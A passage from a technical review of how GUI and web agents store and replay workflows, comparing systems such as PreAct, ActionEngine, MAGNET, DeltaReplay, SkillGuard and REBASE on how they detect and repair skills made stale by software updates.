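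Winston and colleagues found that these declarations raised the share of valid plans from 78% to 91% with GPT-4.1 and from 79% to 96% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tested a version that had the planner but not the component that schedules parallel work. Over 37 tasks on five benchmark websites, this version took 11.7 seconds on average, while the web agent Browser Use took 122.1 seconds and was 28 percentage points less accurate. Browser Use took 80.1 seconds when it had the same stored tools but not the declarations or the planner.

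Checking a plan in advance does not detect an update, however, because it compares one tool's declaration with another's, and after a redesign the declarations may be as out of date as the code. Detecting the change requires the tests that run on the live page, which are optional. Winston and colleagues introduce these tests as a debugging aid, but in their discussion of limitations they rely on them to detect tools that a redesign or an A/B test has broken. If a tool has no live tests, only an error in its own code would reveal the change.

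When a live test fails, the system marks the tool as invalid and writes a new plan without it. This prevents the system from calling the broken tool again, but it is a blunter response than Stagehand's, which finds the new selector and saves it. Winston and colleagues do not describe how an invalid tool gets repaired or returns to use.

The live tests check outcomes, such as whether the browser reached the orders page, so they tolerate small changes in layout. But they can fail even when the tool works, because a CAPTCHA, bot detector or rate limit can keep the expected page from appearing. The system then falls back on generic actions such as clicking and typing, which take longer than the stored tool would have.

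Writing the tools for a new application takes 25 to 90 minutes. Collecting timing data, which the system uses to decide what work to run in parallel, takes another 25 to 45 minutes. Parallel workers can cut either job to 20 to 30 minutes. Winston and colleagues consider this a one-time effort and recommend the method for applications that an agent uses repeatedly. An extensive redesign of the application would presumably require repeating some of the work.

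They also mention expiry dates and periodic re-validation as ways to deal with stale tools before a live test fails, but do not describe an implementation of either. An expiry date is simple, but it does not depend on whether the application has changed, so it discards tools that still work and leaves broken ones in use until the date arrives. Periodic re-validation gives better information because it tests the tool itself. However, a system that re-validates weekly could run a daily task on a stale tool for about a week, and some tools are hard to test without placing an order or sending a message.

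### ActionEngine: crawling first, then writing a program

*ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) builds its memory before receiving any tasks. A crawling agent explores a website and constructs a state machine for the whole application, whereas each of PreAct's covers one kind of task.

Pages that share a template count as one state, even if they show different forums or products. The crawler groups clicks into named operations that lead from one state to another or read information from a page. "Sort posts by newest," for example, means opening the sort menu and choosing New. The crawler tries each selector on the live site to confirm that it finds an element.

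When a request arrives, a model reads the available operations and writes a Python program for the entire task, including any loops and conditions. The program refers to operations by name. A compiler checks that the graph contains a path from each operation to the next, then replaces the names with clicks and keystrokes. The browser can usually run the result without calling the planning model again. Because the memory describes the application, ActionEngine can write a program for a task that no agent has completed before, which PreAct cannot do.

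If an action fails, ActionEngine falls back on re-grounding, or finding the current control that plays the role of the recorded one. A vision model examines the screen and repairs the action, and ActionEngine saves the correction in its state machine. All tasks share the state machine, so repairing a moved search button once helps every later task that uses the button. Li's comparison table lists ActionEngine as having no fallback, but Zhong and colleagues describe this repair as part of their design.

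Zhong and colleagues report that ActionEngine succeeded on 95% of WebArena's Reddit tasks, which take place on a forum site set up for the benchmark, with an average of one model call per task. The strongest vision-only baseline succeeded on 66%. ActionEngine also cut the cost by a factor of 11.8 and halved the time. The gap in success rates is partly due to the choice of baseline, since agents that read the page's structure come much closer to 95% on these tasks.

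These results show that planning from a map of the application helps. They are weaker evidence about updates, because a benchmark site normally keeps the same interface between the crawl and the test. The repair also starts only when an action fails, so an update that changes only what a button does would not trigger it.

### When the test repeats a payment

PreAct tests a program by running it, which repeats the task. A user who asked for one new contact would get two, and if the task was to send an email or pay an invoice, the test would send a second email or make a second payment. Li accepts this objection. The benchmarks avoid the problem because a script resets the application before every run, but applications people use for work seldom allow this. Li regards the storage test as proven only for benchmarks and leaves a safe version to future work, naming read-only checks, dry runs and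 rollback as possible solutions.

A *read-only check* looks at the end state without changing it, for example by searching the contact list for Emilia Gonzalez. It is safe, but immediately after the agent's run it confirms only that the agent succeeded. It does not test the program the model has just compiled from that run, and the test is mainly meant to catch faulty compilation. A system could instead run the new program on the next real request and check the result before storing the program permanently, but the user would bear the risk of one bad run.

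In a *dry run*, the program operates a copy of the application in which nothing has real consequences. This suits a company that automates its own software and already has a test environment, but a company that automates a supplier's portal usually has no such copy. The copy also has to be the same version as the live application, or the program may pass the test and fail in use.

*Rollback* means undoing the effects of the test. A duplicate contact is easy to delete, and a draft order can often be canceled. But a sent email can't be taken back, and a refunded payment still leaves two entries in the accounts.

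The preconditions in Agent JIT Compilation are a partial answer, because a system can check them without performing the action. Winston and colleagues suggest enforcing preconditions at run time before irreversible actions. A system could also test a payment program up to the last screen and stop before pressing Pay. This would show that the form opens and accepts the right values, but it would not test the payment itself, which has the most serious consequences.

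Even a safe test needs an independent evaluator, so someone would have to write a check of the end state for each family of tasks. A simple search is enough to check for a new contact. For a monthly sales report, the evaluator needs the correct figures, or at least the dates the report should cover.

Checks during replay can cause repeated actions too. For example, a program might pay an invoice and then look for the message "Payment complete", which an update has changed to "Payment received". The check fails even though the payment went through, and the agent takes over. The agent may then pay the invoice again unless it first looks at the list of past payments.

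## The case for treating stored workflows as advice to a reasoning model

A model reading the screen would almost certainly take "Payment received" to mean the same as "Payment complete", but a program's check for the exact wording would fail. Some researchers therefore keep a model in charge of every action and put the stored workflow in its prompt as advice.

The advantage is clearest when an update breaks only part of a workflow. Suppose a workflow for filing an expense has five steps, and an update moves the Submit button into a menu. Replay fails at the last step. A model with the workflow in its prompt can follow the first four steps, see that the button is missing, and look for it in the menus, because the workflow lists submitting as the next step.

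This argument assumes that the model can tell which lines still apply, and that the others do no harm. Most experiments so far test the assumption about harm. A smaller group of studies, covered later, tests whether models notice outdated memory.

### Workflows in the prompt

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this approach for web agents. The method finds recurring routines in past successful runs, writes each one as a workflow in plain language, and selects which ones to show the agent for a new task.

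The method can extract workflows offline, from training examples before the agent starts work, or online, from the agent's own runs as tasks come in. The online mode suits software that changes, because a successful run after a redesign can produce a new workflow. But adding a new workflow does not by itself remove the old one.

Wang and colleagues report relative gains in success rate of 24.6% on Mind2Web and 51.1% on WebArena, two benchmarks with more than 1,000 web tasks between them. A relative gain of 51.1% would take an agent from 20 successes in 100 tasks to about 30. The agent also solved WebArena tasks in fewer steps. These results date from 2024, when agents failed more of these tasks and so had more to gain from help.

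Later systems store either code or text, according to the review of earlier work in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026). ASI writes Python functions that the agent calls as single operations, WALT derives tools from a website's structure before any task arrives, and WebXSkill extracts programs with parameters from synthetic runs. All three replace advice with code, which makes the agent depend more on the site staying the same. JEF-Hinter instead condenses past runs into short text hints and retrieves those relevant to the agent's current state. It includes failed runs, so its hints can warn against wrong actions as well as recommend right ones.

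### Storing what updates tend to leave alone

Advice should last longer if it records only things that updates rarely change. *MAGNET* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to phone apps. In what it calls *appearance drift*, a control looks different but does the same thing, as when Twitter's icon changed after it became X. In *workflow drift*, the route to the same goal changes, as when an app moves its currency setting to another menu. The control's function and the user's goal stay the same in both cases, so MAGNET organizes its memory around them.

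MAGNET's *stationary memory* pairs a description of what a control does, such as "click the search icon to start searching", with a cropped image of it. If the agent later uses a control that does the same thing but looks different, MAGNET adds the new image to the same entry. The *procedural memory* holds workflows such as "Search and Install an App", with placeholders for names and search terms, and can keep several workflows for one goal. A planning model reads the relevant workflows and the current screenshot and divides the task into subtasks. An acting model then uses the stored images to find each control on the live screen. In one test, an agent without memory opened Threads when the task required Tumblr, and giving it the stored Tumblr icon corrected the mistake.

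MAGNET ranks the entries that match a request by a retention score, *R* = exp(−*g*/*n*), where *n* is the number of times the agent has retrieved the entry and *g* is the number of retrievals since it was last used. Creation date only breaks ties. This formula can favor stale workflows because it gives higher scores to entries retrieved more often, whether or not they succeeded. For example, an old workflow that the agent has retrieved 50 times, most recently 10 retrievals ago, scores 0.82. A replacement retrieved once, also 10 retrievals ago, scores about 0.00005. If MAGNET retrieves both workflows, the model can choose the one that fits the screen, but if it retrieves only the top entry, the model never receives the new one.

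The gains were small. On the 61 easy tasks of AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs real Android apps in an emulator, MAGNET succeeded on 42.62% and Agent-S, which also stores workflows, on 40.98%, a difference of one task. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues filled MAGNET's memory from a different dataset, then ran the AndroidWorld tasks repeatedly, saving new memories after each pass. Over three rounds, success rose from 31.14% to 40.98%, and the share of retrieved workflows that came from that dataset fell from 100% to 26%. This shows that continued use can displace unsuitable memories. A stale workflow for the same app and goal would probably be harder to displace, because it matches the request as well as its replacement does.

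*UI-KOBE* (Chai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a map of the app instead of a workflow. An exploring agent takes 300 steps in each app and records the screens it finds and the actions that connect them. As in ActionEngine, pages that differ only in their content count as one node. The average map has 54 nodes and 226 edges and costs $6.20 to build. The paper gives the building time as 3.2 hours in one place and 6.4 in another.

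Whereas ActionEngine compiles a whole program from its map, UI-KOBE uses the map to offer the model a short list of options at each step:

1. It retrieves stored screens that resemble the current one, and a model picks the right node or rejects them all.
2. If a node matches, the model chooses among the actions the map records for that screen, declaring the task complete, and an action of its own.
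3. A separate model reads the chosen instruction and finds the place to tap on the current screenshot.
4. If no node matches, a planner works from the screenshot until the agent reaches a screen on the map again.

The map stores instructions in words and the system finds the target afresh each time, so a button can move without making the map wrong. The map raised the success rate of a small 4-billion-parameter model from 58.6% to 70.7% on AndroidWorld and from 26% to 61% on A3, a benchmark of live online apps. The much larger Qwen3.5-Plus gained less on both, rising from 66.8% to 77.6% on AndroidWorld and from 52% to 78% on A3.

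The small model was also the worst at working without the map. In one failed task, the map lacked the action it needed, and the model's own instruction led to the wrong screen. Two larger models recovered in the same situation. An update would leave more screens off the map, so the models that benefit most from the map would probably also be the most affected by its errors. UI-KOBE does not extend the map during tasks, so after a major change the map would lack the new screens until someone repaired it or ran the exploration again, a limitation that Chai and colleagues acknowledge.

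### When the advice does not fit

Models do not reliably ignore advice that doesn't apply. While evaluating their memory system, DeltaReplay, Bai and colleagues added stored records to a Qwen3.8-Flash agent's prompt at every step. On 48 AndroidWorld tasks where memory held only records of other tasks in the same app, the success rate fell from 39.6% (19 tasks) to 25.0% (12 tasks). On 26 tasks in apps that memory did not cover, it fell from 30.8% to 11.5%.

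This crude version of prompting always added the five most similar steps it found, however weak the resemblance, so it added advice from other apps for apps the memory didn't cover. A similarity threshold might have prevented some of the harm. The results still show that a capable model can be misled by its memory even when it can see the current screen.

How a system looks up its records also matters. *Darwinian Memory* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines reasoning with replay. A planning model divides a task into subtasks, and if a stored subtask matches, the system replays its actions. The plan describes each subtask by a precondition (what the screen must show) and a goal. To score a match, the system multiplies the similarity between the planned and stored preconditions by the similarity between their goals, so a record with a nearly identical goal (0.95) but a different starting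 screen (0.3) scores only about 0.29.

When Mi and colleagues used the goal alone as the key for retrieving memories, success on AndroidWorld was 29.7%, compared with 41.0% for the same agent without memory in its best round and 66.4% for the full system. Goals such as "open the search page" recur in many situations, and a recorded sequence of taps fits only some of them. One agent failed a task about to-do items due on a certain date after reusing memory for every action. Mi and colleagues suggest that it relied on a matching but wrong memory, such as a date from an earlier run.

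A better key would not necessarily catch an update. If the planner describes the new version of a screen in the same words ("the contacts list is open"), the precondition still matches and the system replays the old taps. Darwinian Memory has two other mechanisms that could help:

- *Removal.* The system deletes a record after three failures, and it also prunes records that the agent rarely uses or that have failed before. A model judges success, but its instructions are to assume success if the history of actions looks right, unless the final screenshot clearly contradicts it. Silent failures would often pass this test.
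- *Fresh attempts.* Now and then the system ignores a matching record and lets the model do the subtask again. This samples the live app even when nothing has visibly failed. But the new run overwrites the old one only if it is shorter. If an update adds a confirmation page, the correct run becomes longer, and the old record stays.

Removing any one of three other components, including the pruning, lowered success to between 36.6% and 40.1%. Stored runs therefore helped this agent only when all the safeguards were in place.

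### DeltaReplay: deciding one step at a time

Bai and colleagues attribute many of these failures to systems that accept or reject a record as a whole. A record often fits a new task except for one typed name. Accepting the record makes the agent enter the old name, and rejecting it discards the steps that would have worked. DeltaReplay decides separately for each recorded step whether to replay it, adapt it or leave the choice to the model.

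DeltaReplay stores past runs in a *transition graph*. Each node holds a screenshot and a text version of the screen's element list, and each edge holds an action's type, its target and any typed text. Each run is a path through the graph, stored with its task description. DeltaReplay never edits these records.

During a new task, the agent tracks its position along a recorded path and compares the live screen with the screen recorded at that point. This *structural match* combines the similarity of the visible text with the overlap in the types and arrangement of elements. The thresholds are looser when the agent is following a path (0.60 for text and 0.70 for structure) than when it is looking for a place to join one (0.65 and 0.80). A very close text match is also enough on its own.

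If the live screen has no matching position, DeltaReplay uses a *selector*, which collects up to eight recorded steps whose screens resemble the live one. A model then picks the correct next step or rejects them all. If either stage yields a step, DeltaReplay looks for the current control that plays the same role as the recorded target. It identifies the control by its surroundings in the element list, so the control's index may have changed.

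The system then takes one of three routes:

- *Route A, replay.* If the step contains no values from the old task and its target is on the screen, DeltaReplay executes it without asking the base agent, the model that would otherwise choose the action.
- *Route B, re-ground with new parameters.* If the step contains old values, DeltaReplay lines up the old and new task descriptions word by word, substitutes the new values, and looks for the matching control.
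- *Route C, discard.* In all other cases, the base agent chooses the action with the same prompt it would have had without memory.

DeltaReplay uses simple rules to identify steps that contain old values. A step counts if it types text that is not in both the old and new descriptions, taps a label with a word that only the old description uses, taps a list item whose content is not on the current screen, gives an answer, or declares the task finished. The rules are stricter for steps borrowed from a different task in the same app, so DeltaReplay reuses only their navigation.

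If *â*<sub>A</sub> is the action that Route A proposes, *â*<sub>B</sub> the one from Route B and *a*<sub>C</sub> the base agent's choice, the rule for the action at step *t* is:

*a*<sub>t</sub> = *â*<sub>A</sub> if Route A finds an action; otherwise *â*<sub>B</sub> if Route B finds one; otherwise *a*<sub>C</sub>.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the method with a record of turning WiFi off and a request to turn it on. In a possible run, the selector has no position to track at the start, so it examines the recorded steps and picks the one that opens the settings. The next screens match, and Route A replays the taps that lead to the WiFi page. The next recorded step taps a control labeled "off", a word found only in the old description. Route B pairs "off" with "on" and looks for a control labeled "on". If it finds none, or several, the base agent takes that step. Otherwise DeltaReplay taps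 the control. It does not simply copy the recorded decision to finish, because that decision belongs to the old task.

### What step-by-step reuse gains

Bai and colleagues ran DeltaReplay with two models. On all 116 AndroidWorld tasks, success rose 10.3 percentage points with Qwen3-VL-30B, from 43.1% to 53.4%, and 7.8 points with Qwen3.8-Flash, from 49.1% to 56.9%. On 60 SPA-Bench tasks, which they ran in Chinese apps on a real phone, the gains were 25.0 and 16.6 points.

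The AndroidWorld results with Qwen3.8-Flash depend on how closely the stored records fit the task. GUI-explorer, adapted here from an earlier method, adds short notes to the prompt about what each recorded action does.

| Closest record in memory | Tasks | No memory | Records in the prompt | GUI-explorer | DeltaReplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 20 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
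| The same kind of task with other values | 22 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Other tasks in the same app | 48 | 39.6% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 41.7% |
| Nothing from the app | 26 | 30.8% | 11.5% | 23.1% | 34.6% |

On the 22 tasks of a known kind with new values, replaying the record exactly succeeded only 9.1% of the time because it entered the old names and dates. Success rose to 63.6% when the agent ignored memory and to 86.4% with DeltaReplay. GUI-explorer also reached 86.4%, so advice in the prompt can match the success rate of a far more elaborate system when the record fits. GUI-explorer was slower, however, at 15.9 seconds per step against 12.6 for DeltaReplay.

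DeltaReplay outperforms prompting mainly because it avoids harm from records that don't fit, which requires being able to reject them. Without Route C and the screen check, success on the 22 tasks fell to 45.5%, below the result without memory. On 30 tasks with only loosely related records, removing the screen check and the selector cut success from 50.0% to 20.0%.

The SPA-Bench gains are probably too high. Bai and colleagues built the SPA-Bench memory partly from the same base-agent runs they report as the baseline, so 32 of the 33 tasks without their own record were tasks that both models had just failed. Some of these would succeed on a second attempt without memory. The AndroidWorld gains are more trustworthy because that memory came from separate runs.

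On both benchmarks, Bai and colleagues ran each task only once and used a model to judge success. The model agreed with AndroidWorld's own checkers in 91.5% of the cases where a comparison was possible. DeltaReplay also found its records by the benchmark's task identifiers, whereas an office system would have to find them from the wording of a request.

### New tasks on unchanged software

The experiments with DeltaReplay, MAGNET, UI-KOBE and Darwinian Memory change the task, and some change the app or the type of app, but none reports comparing versions of the same app. Sun and colleagues present updates as the reason for building MAGNET, but their tests of changed conditions use unfamiliar tasks, apps and categories of app.

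A record of the wrong task, such as one for another contact or errand, contains evidence that it doesn't fit, because its description differs from the request. A stale record of the same task has the right description, the right app and often the right values. DeltaReplay's selector prompt labels such a record a "SUCCESSFUL run of exactly the current goal", which would still be true after an update. The ability to reject records of other tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent would reject stale ones.

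DeltaReplay's design suggests how it would respond to different kinds of update. If an update inserted a page, the live screen would probably match nothing in memory, so the base agent would handle the page and replay could resume on the next familiar screen. If an update moved a button so far that DeltaReplay could not find it, the base agent would take over without seeing the recorded step, so the model would lose the hint to look for Submit. If an update changed only what a button does, Route A would still tap it, as MobiMem would.

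SPA-Bench contains one sign of what app updates do to stored material. Its evaluator can check whether certain words appear on the screen at the end of a task, but Bai and colleagues turned this check off because the benchmark's developers had collected the words from older versions of the apps.

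## The case for repairing stored skills when the software changes, before a run fails

Some researchers want to repair stored workflows as soon as the software changes, instead of waiting for a run to go wrong.

The main argument for early repair is that some failures are silent, while Stagehand, PreAct and DeltaReplay respond only to visible signs of trouble. *REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) measured the problem on nine Android apps. A small model using records from the previous version of each app succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% when it had no records. In 62.2% of executions, the agent still found an element to act on at a step the update had broken, and it did not notice the mismatch until three steps later.

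Repairing skills when the software changes can also save work. If an update moves a button in an expenses app that 200 employees use through separate agents, each agent may have to find the new position, whereas one repair at the time of the update fixes the skill for all of them. A repair before the first run after the update can also prevent a wrong payment.

Few people seem to do this maintenance by hand. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how developers reuse skill files, reports that 53% of adopted skills were never updated after adoption, though some may not have needed it. The study recommends alerts when the original skill changes and periodic checks of the paths and versions that a skill mentions.

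To repair stored skills automatically, a system must detect that the software has changed, find the instructions this affects, and correct them without damaging the others. Most research so far assumes the system already knows about the change and concentrates on finding and correcting the affected instructions.

### Contracts between a skill and its environment

Suppose a skill file for deploying a website mentions version 3 twice, once in a comment ("written when version 3 was current") and once in an instruction to install exactly version 3 of a package. When version 4 comes out, only the instruction may need to change. A monitor that flags every outdated number will alert the user about the comment unnecessarily, and one that reads only formal dependency lists will miss instructions written in ordinary sentences.

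*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a system that turns a skill file into a list of contracts, which are testable assumptions about the services, packages and settings the skill depends on. Each contract records the type of assumption, its role, the value to check, and the passage in the skill that contains the value. The role is operational if the skill needs the value to work, and incidental otherwise.

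SkillGuard extracts the contracts in two passes. A program first searches the text for 15 families of patterns, including web addresses, version constraints, environment variables and configuration file names. A model then adds assumptions that are hard to express as patterns, such as the expected format of a response, and assigns each record a role. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records.

SkillGuard describes a known change as *d* = (*t*, *o*, *n*, *s*), which gives its type, old value, new value and the source of the information. It reports a violation if an operational contract has a type compatible with the change and a value that matches the old one. Two values match if one contains the other or if they share at least two meaningful words, or just one when the types fit closely. For example, a contract on the address `api.shop.com/v1/orders` would match a notice that `/v1/orders`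 has moved to `/v2/orders`.

The violated contract also shows where to make the repair. SkillGuard gives a model the skill, the contract, the relevant passage, the old and new values if it has them, and instructions for that type of change. The model writes two candidate repairs, and SkillGuard accepts the first one that passes its check. For simple substitutions, the new value must appear in the skill and the old value must be gone. This check is done on the text without running the skill, so SkillGuard can accept a repair that does not work.

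### Detection and repair on DriftBench

Fan and colleagues built the DriftBench benchmark from 49 existing skills for software work. It covers eight types of change: web addresses, version numbers, configuration, migration to a new API, deprecated features, data formats, authentication and dependencies.

A model proposed 422 changes that might break one of the skills. A second model and the researchers checked them and kept 174, each paired with a skill that it partly invalidates. Another 107 pairs came from the package registries and changelogs of real software. To test for false alarms, Fan and colleagues added 599 pairs in which the skill remains valid: 49 with no difference, 300 with different formatting and 250 with changed values that do not matter to the skill. People audited a fifth of the 880 pairs and corrected details in 14, but found no wrong labels.

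| Method | Known changes detected | False alarms | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of old and new text | 30% | 0% | Both texts |
| Scan for outdated packages | 11% | 10% | A database of versions |
| Automatic test of every address and version | 30% | 40% | The live services |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 76% | 0% | Contracts and a description of the change |
| Simulated trial run of the skill | 100% | 0% | A complete working environment |

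SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 valid pairs, which matters because users soon ignore a monitor that often warns them for no reason. Its detection rate ranged from 24% to 76%, depending on which of five models extracted the contracts. For all these results, SkillGuard received a description of each change, including the old value.

With the best model, SkillGuard detected 32 of 42 changes and repaired 25, summed across types of change. It detected and repaired all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers. It detected two of the three authentication changes but repaired neither, because a new login method usually requires different steps, not just a new value. The numbers are small, but the difference between replacing a value and changing the steps matters for computer-use agents, since many interface updates add a page or reorder steps.

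In a separate test of live monitoring on the 49 skills, SkillGuard received no list of changes and had to check the contracts against package registries, web addresses and similar public evidence. It flagged 12 of the 22 skills that the researchers had labeled outdated beforehand and missed the other 10. It also flagged two skills that they had labeled current, but a later review judged both to be outdated, so all 14 flags were correct by that review.

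Fan and colleagues also tested how much a model needs to know to repair a skill. A model told only that a skill was stale repaired 2 of 20. Given a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20, and given the violated contract, it repaired 25 of 32. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the last two results could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what changed, which the user of a supplier's portal often does not know.

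### Updating a whole set of skills after a release

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can update a set of skills after a real software release, which changes many things at once. It covers 105 releases from 57 public code repositories, mostly for AI software. For each release, the researchers prepared skills that explain how to use the older version, and an expert checked these skills against the code. The agent receives the skills and the release's official patch, a line-by-line record of what changed in the source code. It has to correct the guidance that the patch makes wrong and leave the rest alone.

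One release can break parts of a skill that look unrelated. Version 2.3.0 of Flask, a tool for building websites, removed a setting called `FLASK_ENV`. This made several parts of one skill obsolete, including rows in a reference table, instructions that used a related setting, and lines in a script. An agent that searched the skill only for `FLASK_ENV` would miss some of them.

To score the agents, Duan and colleagues marked every skill line that the patch shows to be wrong, using a script to find candidates and people to verify them. The median release made 92 lines obsolete. If *G* is the set of obsolete lines and *R* is the set of lines that the agent deleted or rewrote, then:

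- Recall = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|, the share of obsolete lines that the agent changed.
- Precision = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|, the share of the agent's changes that were to obsolete lines.
- *F*<sub>1</sub> = 2|*G* ∩ *R*| / (|*G*| + |*R*|), which is high only if both are high.

For example, an agent that changes 100 lines, including 69 of the 92 obsolete ones, scores about 72%. It leaves 23 obsolete lines in place and changes 31 that the patch did not show to be obsolete.

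The six models averaged between 29.9% and 69.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the obsolete lines, but only 55.7% of its changes were to such lines. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the obsolete lines, though about 75% of its changes were to such lines. Newer models would probably do better, but taking the best of three attempts per release raised Claude Opus 4.6's average only to 76.1%.

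Finding the affected skill files is part of the difficulty. When Duan and colleagues told the agents which files these were on 20 of the hardest releases, the average score rose from 32.8% to 45.0%. The agents still had to find the incorrect lines within those files and choose suitable edits. A partly corrected skill is also risky, because a user who sees that it was updated for the new release may trust the errors that remain.

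Deleting all the skills at each release would avoid this risk but lose their benefit. In a test on ten repositories, GPT-5.4 did about as well with the skills alone as with the full source code (8.68 and 8.64 out of 10), while using about 52,000 tokens instead of 273,000.

These scores overstate the problem in one respect, because Duan and colleagues included only releases they knew had made some skill lines obsolete. The scoring also penalizes even harmless rewording of a valid line. Duan and colleagues did not run new tasks with the updated skills, so the effect of the remaining errors on an agent's work is unknown.

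### Keeping the old rule as well as the new one

Repairing a skill usually overwrites the old instruction, which is a mistake during a staged rollout or if the developer later withdraws the update. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem state collapse. An agent that keeps only its latest knowledge loses the earlier rule and the reason it once applied.

Their method, EvoMem, adds a history of changes to an agent's existing memory. Whenever the agent revises or replaces something it has stored, EvoMem saves a patch:

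*p*<sub>t</sub> = (τ<sub>t</sub>, *C*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>, *C*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>, *r*<sub>t</sub>, *z*<sub>t</sub>, *e*<sub>t</sub>)

The patch contains the time, the memory before and after, the reason, a short summary, and the evidence that prompted the change. In the expenses example, the old entry might be "press Submit in the toolbar" and the new one "open the menu and press Submit", with a note that the toolbar button was missing on a certain date. EvoMem never edits or deletes earlier patches. For each new task, it retrieves the most relevant patches and shows them to the model with the current memory. An agent that finds the old toolbar on a colleague's computer can see that the earlier instruction may still apply.

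Xu and colleagues tested EvoMem on EvoArena, a benchmark made of chains in which a task or setting changes from one version to the next. In one terminal chain, the goal is always to publish a web page on a given server port, but later versions change the deployment method, the path, the permissions and the rules for code branches. EvoArena has 441 terminal tasks in chains of four or five versions, 50 chains of coding tasks from 12 repositories, and 505 questions about users whose preferences change over long conversations.

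Averaged over the three areas, agents without EvoMem solved 39.6% of the steps. EvoMem raised this by 1.5 percentage points and accuracy on whole chains by 3.7 points. In the terminal and preference tests, a chain counts as solved only if the agent solves every step. In the coding tests, chain accuracy is the share of the chain that the agent completes before its first failure.

| Area | Steps, without EvoMem | Steps, with EvoMem | Chains, without EvoMem | Chains, with EvoMem |
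|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 43.6% | 46.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Coding tasks | 27.9% | 28.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| User preferences | 47.3% | 49.0% | 40.0% | 43.2% |

EvoMem did not help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 solved fewer coding steps with it, and GLM-5.1 did worse on the preference questions. In the terminal tests, the gain from EvoMem was 8.3 points when the agent reused terms from the patches in its later reasoning or commands, and 2.6 points when it did not. But the tasks where the agent reused these terms were also much easier for it without EvoMem, so the patches may not explain the whole difference.

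EvoMem helps an agent keep track of changes it already has some way of learning about, but does not discover updates itself. It records a change only after the agent has revised its memory, and in the terminal and coding tests each task comes with instructions for the current version.

### Applications without useful change notes

SkillGuard can read package registries, and the agents in *Repo2Skill-Evo* receive the exact changes to the source code. A company that automates a supplier's portal has no registry or source changes to check, so something else has to prompt the maintenance. Contracts are also harder to test on such a portal. SkillGuard can check whether the portal's address still works, but no public registry would show that Save now publishes a document to the whole team.

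A new version number is the simplest trigger, and Wu and colleagues tested it on real apps. Their system, REBASE, keeps copies of the stored workflows on the phone and in the cloud. When a new version comes out, a cloud computer installs it on a virtual phone and replays every stored workflow. At each step, it checks that the recorded control is present and that the next screen resembles the recorded one. If a step fails, a strong model works out replacement steps, and REBASE saves them under the new version number. Phones still on the old version can keep their old workflows, which avoids the staged-rollout problem.

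The phone also checks each step as it runs a workflow after an update. If a step fails, the phone sends the cloud a description of the problem, starting with the smallest useful amount of data. In a preliminary test, comparing the old and new lists of on-screen elements around the failed control was enough to repair 79.1% of failing steps. A before-and-after comparison of the screen can therefore partly replace change notes.

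With REBASE, agents succeeded 93.8% of the time on the new versions, about as often as agents with records made on those versions. Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

- Without the steps triggered by an update, success fell only to 90.5%. But agents executed 2.4 stale steps per run instead of 0.1.
- Without the repairs triggered by a failed step, success fell to 80.6%. On three apps whose new versions the cloud could not obtain, it fell from 88.0% to 56.4%.

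Most of REBASE's success therefore comes from repairing failures well, and maintenance before the first run mainly prevents wrong actions along the way. The value of early maintenance depends heavily on the task, since a few wrong taps may do no harm in a notes app, but a single wrong tap in a banking app could send money to the wrong account.

Wu and colleagues tested version numbers as a trigger for repair under favorable conditions, using open-source Android apps and choosing updates that had changed a screen on a recorded path. This trigger would also miss A/B tests and server-side changes.

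*Scheduled test runs*, which Winston and colleagues suggest alongside expiry dates, do not depend on an announcement from the developer. A system could run each stored workflow every night on a test account and repair those that fail. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, calls for similar tests of a skill's behavior before and after a change. If the system tests a daily workflow every *k* days and updates arrive at random times, about *k*/2 runs on average will use the stale version before the next test. With weekly tests, that is three or four runs.

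The obstacles are the same as for PreAct's storage test, which can repeat a payment and needs an independent evaluator. REBASE could not replay 13.3% of its stored workflows in the cloud because they needed a login, a payment or a particular state of the phone.

*Repeated crawling* maps the application again and compares the new map with the old one. The differences could tell a maintenance agent which screens and controls have changed, including some changes that replay misses. For example, if an export dialog shows its default date range, the comparison would show that "last calendar month" had become "last 30 days", even though every recorded click still works.

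UI-KOBE's exploration cost $6.20 per app, so weekly crawls of 50 apps would cost about $310 a week. The comparison would also pick up a lot of ordinary content, such as new messages and changing prices, and the system would need something like SkillGuard's distinction between operational and incidental values to filter it out. The crawler would also have to press a button to learn whether its effect had changed, and pressing a Pay button could make a real payment.

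*Run statistics* take less work to collect because the system already has them. *SkillWiki* (2026) describes a platform that tracks each skill's success rate, running time and failure patterns, and proposes repairing or retiring the skill when they get worse. This catches gradual decline across many runs, but the original problem remains because a silent failure counts as a success. Running time may give a small clue if an update makes the agent take extra steps, but it would stay the same if the update only changed a default in an export dialog.

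## Whether replay checks catch steps that run but no longer do the job

A check during replay could catch a silent failure without a model call, before the run statistics record it as a success, if it tested whether the step still does its job. Most tools instead test whether the control is still there. For example, when Stagehand runs an action from its hosted cache, it turns off self-healing and returns to the model only if the saved selector no longer finds an element.

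Finding the control shows that the step can run. It does not show that pressing the control still has the effect it had when the agent recorded the step. Wu and colleagues separate these two claims in the check that REBASE makes at each step. If *f*<sub>k</sub> is the recorded description of the control at step *k*, *S*<sub>k</sub> is the live screen, and *R*<sub>k+1</sub> is the screen that followed in the recording, the step passes only if ν<sub>k</sub> = 1:

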